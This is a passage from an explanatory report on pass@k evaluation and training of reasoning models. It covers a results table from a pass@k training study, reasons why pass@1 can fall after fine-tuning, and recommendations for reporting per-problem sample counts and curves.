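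These objections are weaker than they look. Training for pass@1 also gets no signal when every sample is wrong. A weak signal on well-solved problems may even help, since Yuan and colleagues found that training on such problems contributes to declines in pass@k at large k. Barakat and colleagues show that Yu's further objection, that pass@k offers no distinct direction for training, holds only for a single problem.

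Pass@k training looks better in experiments. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) puts a model's sampled solutions into groups of k and rewards a whole group if any solution in it is correct. With 32 samples and k = 8, this method gives the most training weight to problems that the model solves 25% of the time, compared with 50% for pass@1 training. Each cell in the next table shows pass@1 followed by pass@k.

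| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, puzzles | Qwen2.5-32B, puzzles | Seed1.5-VL-Small, visual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 62.9 / 76.4 |
| For pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 63.7 / 78.9 |
| For pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
| For pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Training for pass@k gave the 7B model a higher pass@1 than training for pass@1 did, but it gave the other two models a pass@1 that was 0.7 points lower. Training for pass@k first and then for pass@1 gave all three models their best scores on both measures. Chen, Qin and colleagues don't compare this with two rounds of pass@1 training, so some of the gain may come from the additional training.

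Differences in initial pass@1 may explain why Barakat and colleagues saw pass@1 decline. Their model started at 70%, so it could lose accuracy on many easy problems. The 7B model started below 5%, so its pass@1 could not fall far. Seed1.5-VL-Small fits this explanation, since its pass@1 on MathVision fell from 54.6% to 53.9% after pass@k training. Because these experiments trained for small values of k, they don't show whether the method would prevent losses at k in the hundreds.

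### What to report

No single k suits every use, so evaluators should report the pass@k curves for the fine-tuned model and its base model, from k = 1 to the largest k their samples support. They should also report the difference between the curves, with a confidence band that holds at every k.

Evaluators should also count the problems gained and lost, because the pass@k curve shows only the net change. DeepScaleR's net loss of 21 problems came from 33 lost and 12 gained. The same net loss could have come from 100 lost and 79 gained, which would matter much more to someone who relied on the base model for particular tasks. Listing how often each model solved these problems would help readers distinguish clear changes from single lucky successes.

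The simplest way to provide all of this is to publish the number of samples and the number of correct solutions for each problem. Readers can then estimate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of samples, and Cover@τ for any threshold that the samples can resolve. In its comment, Princeton University also asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task. Developers who have to keep dangerous test tasks secret could still publish these counts under anonymous labels, along with the token limit, sampling settings and checking method.
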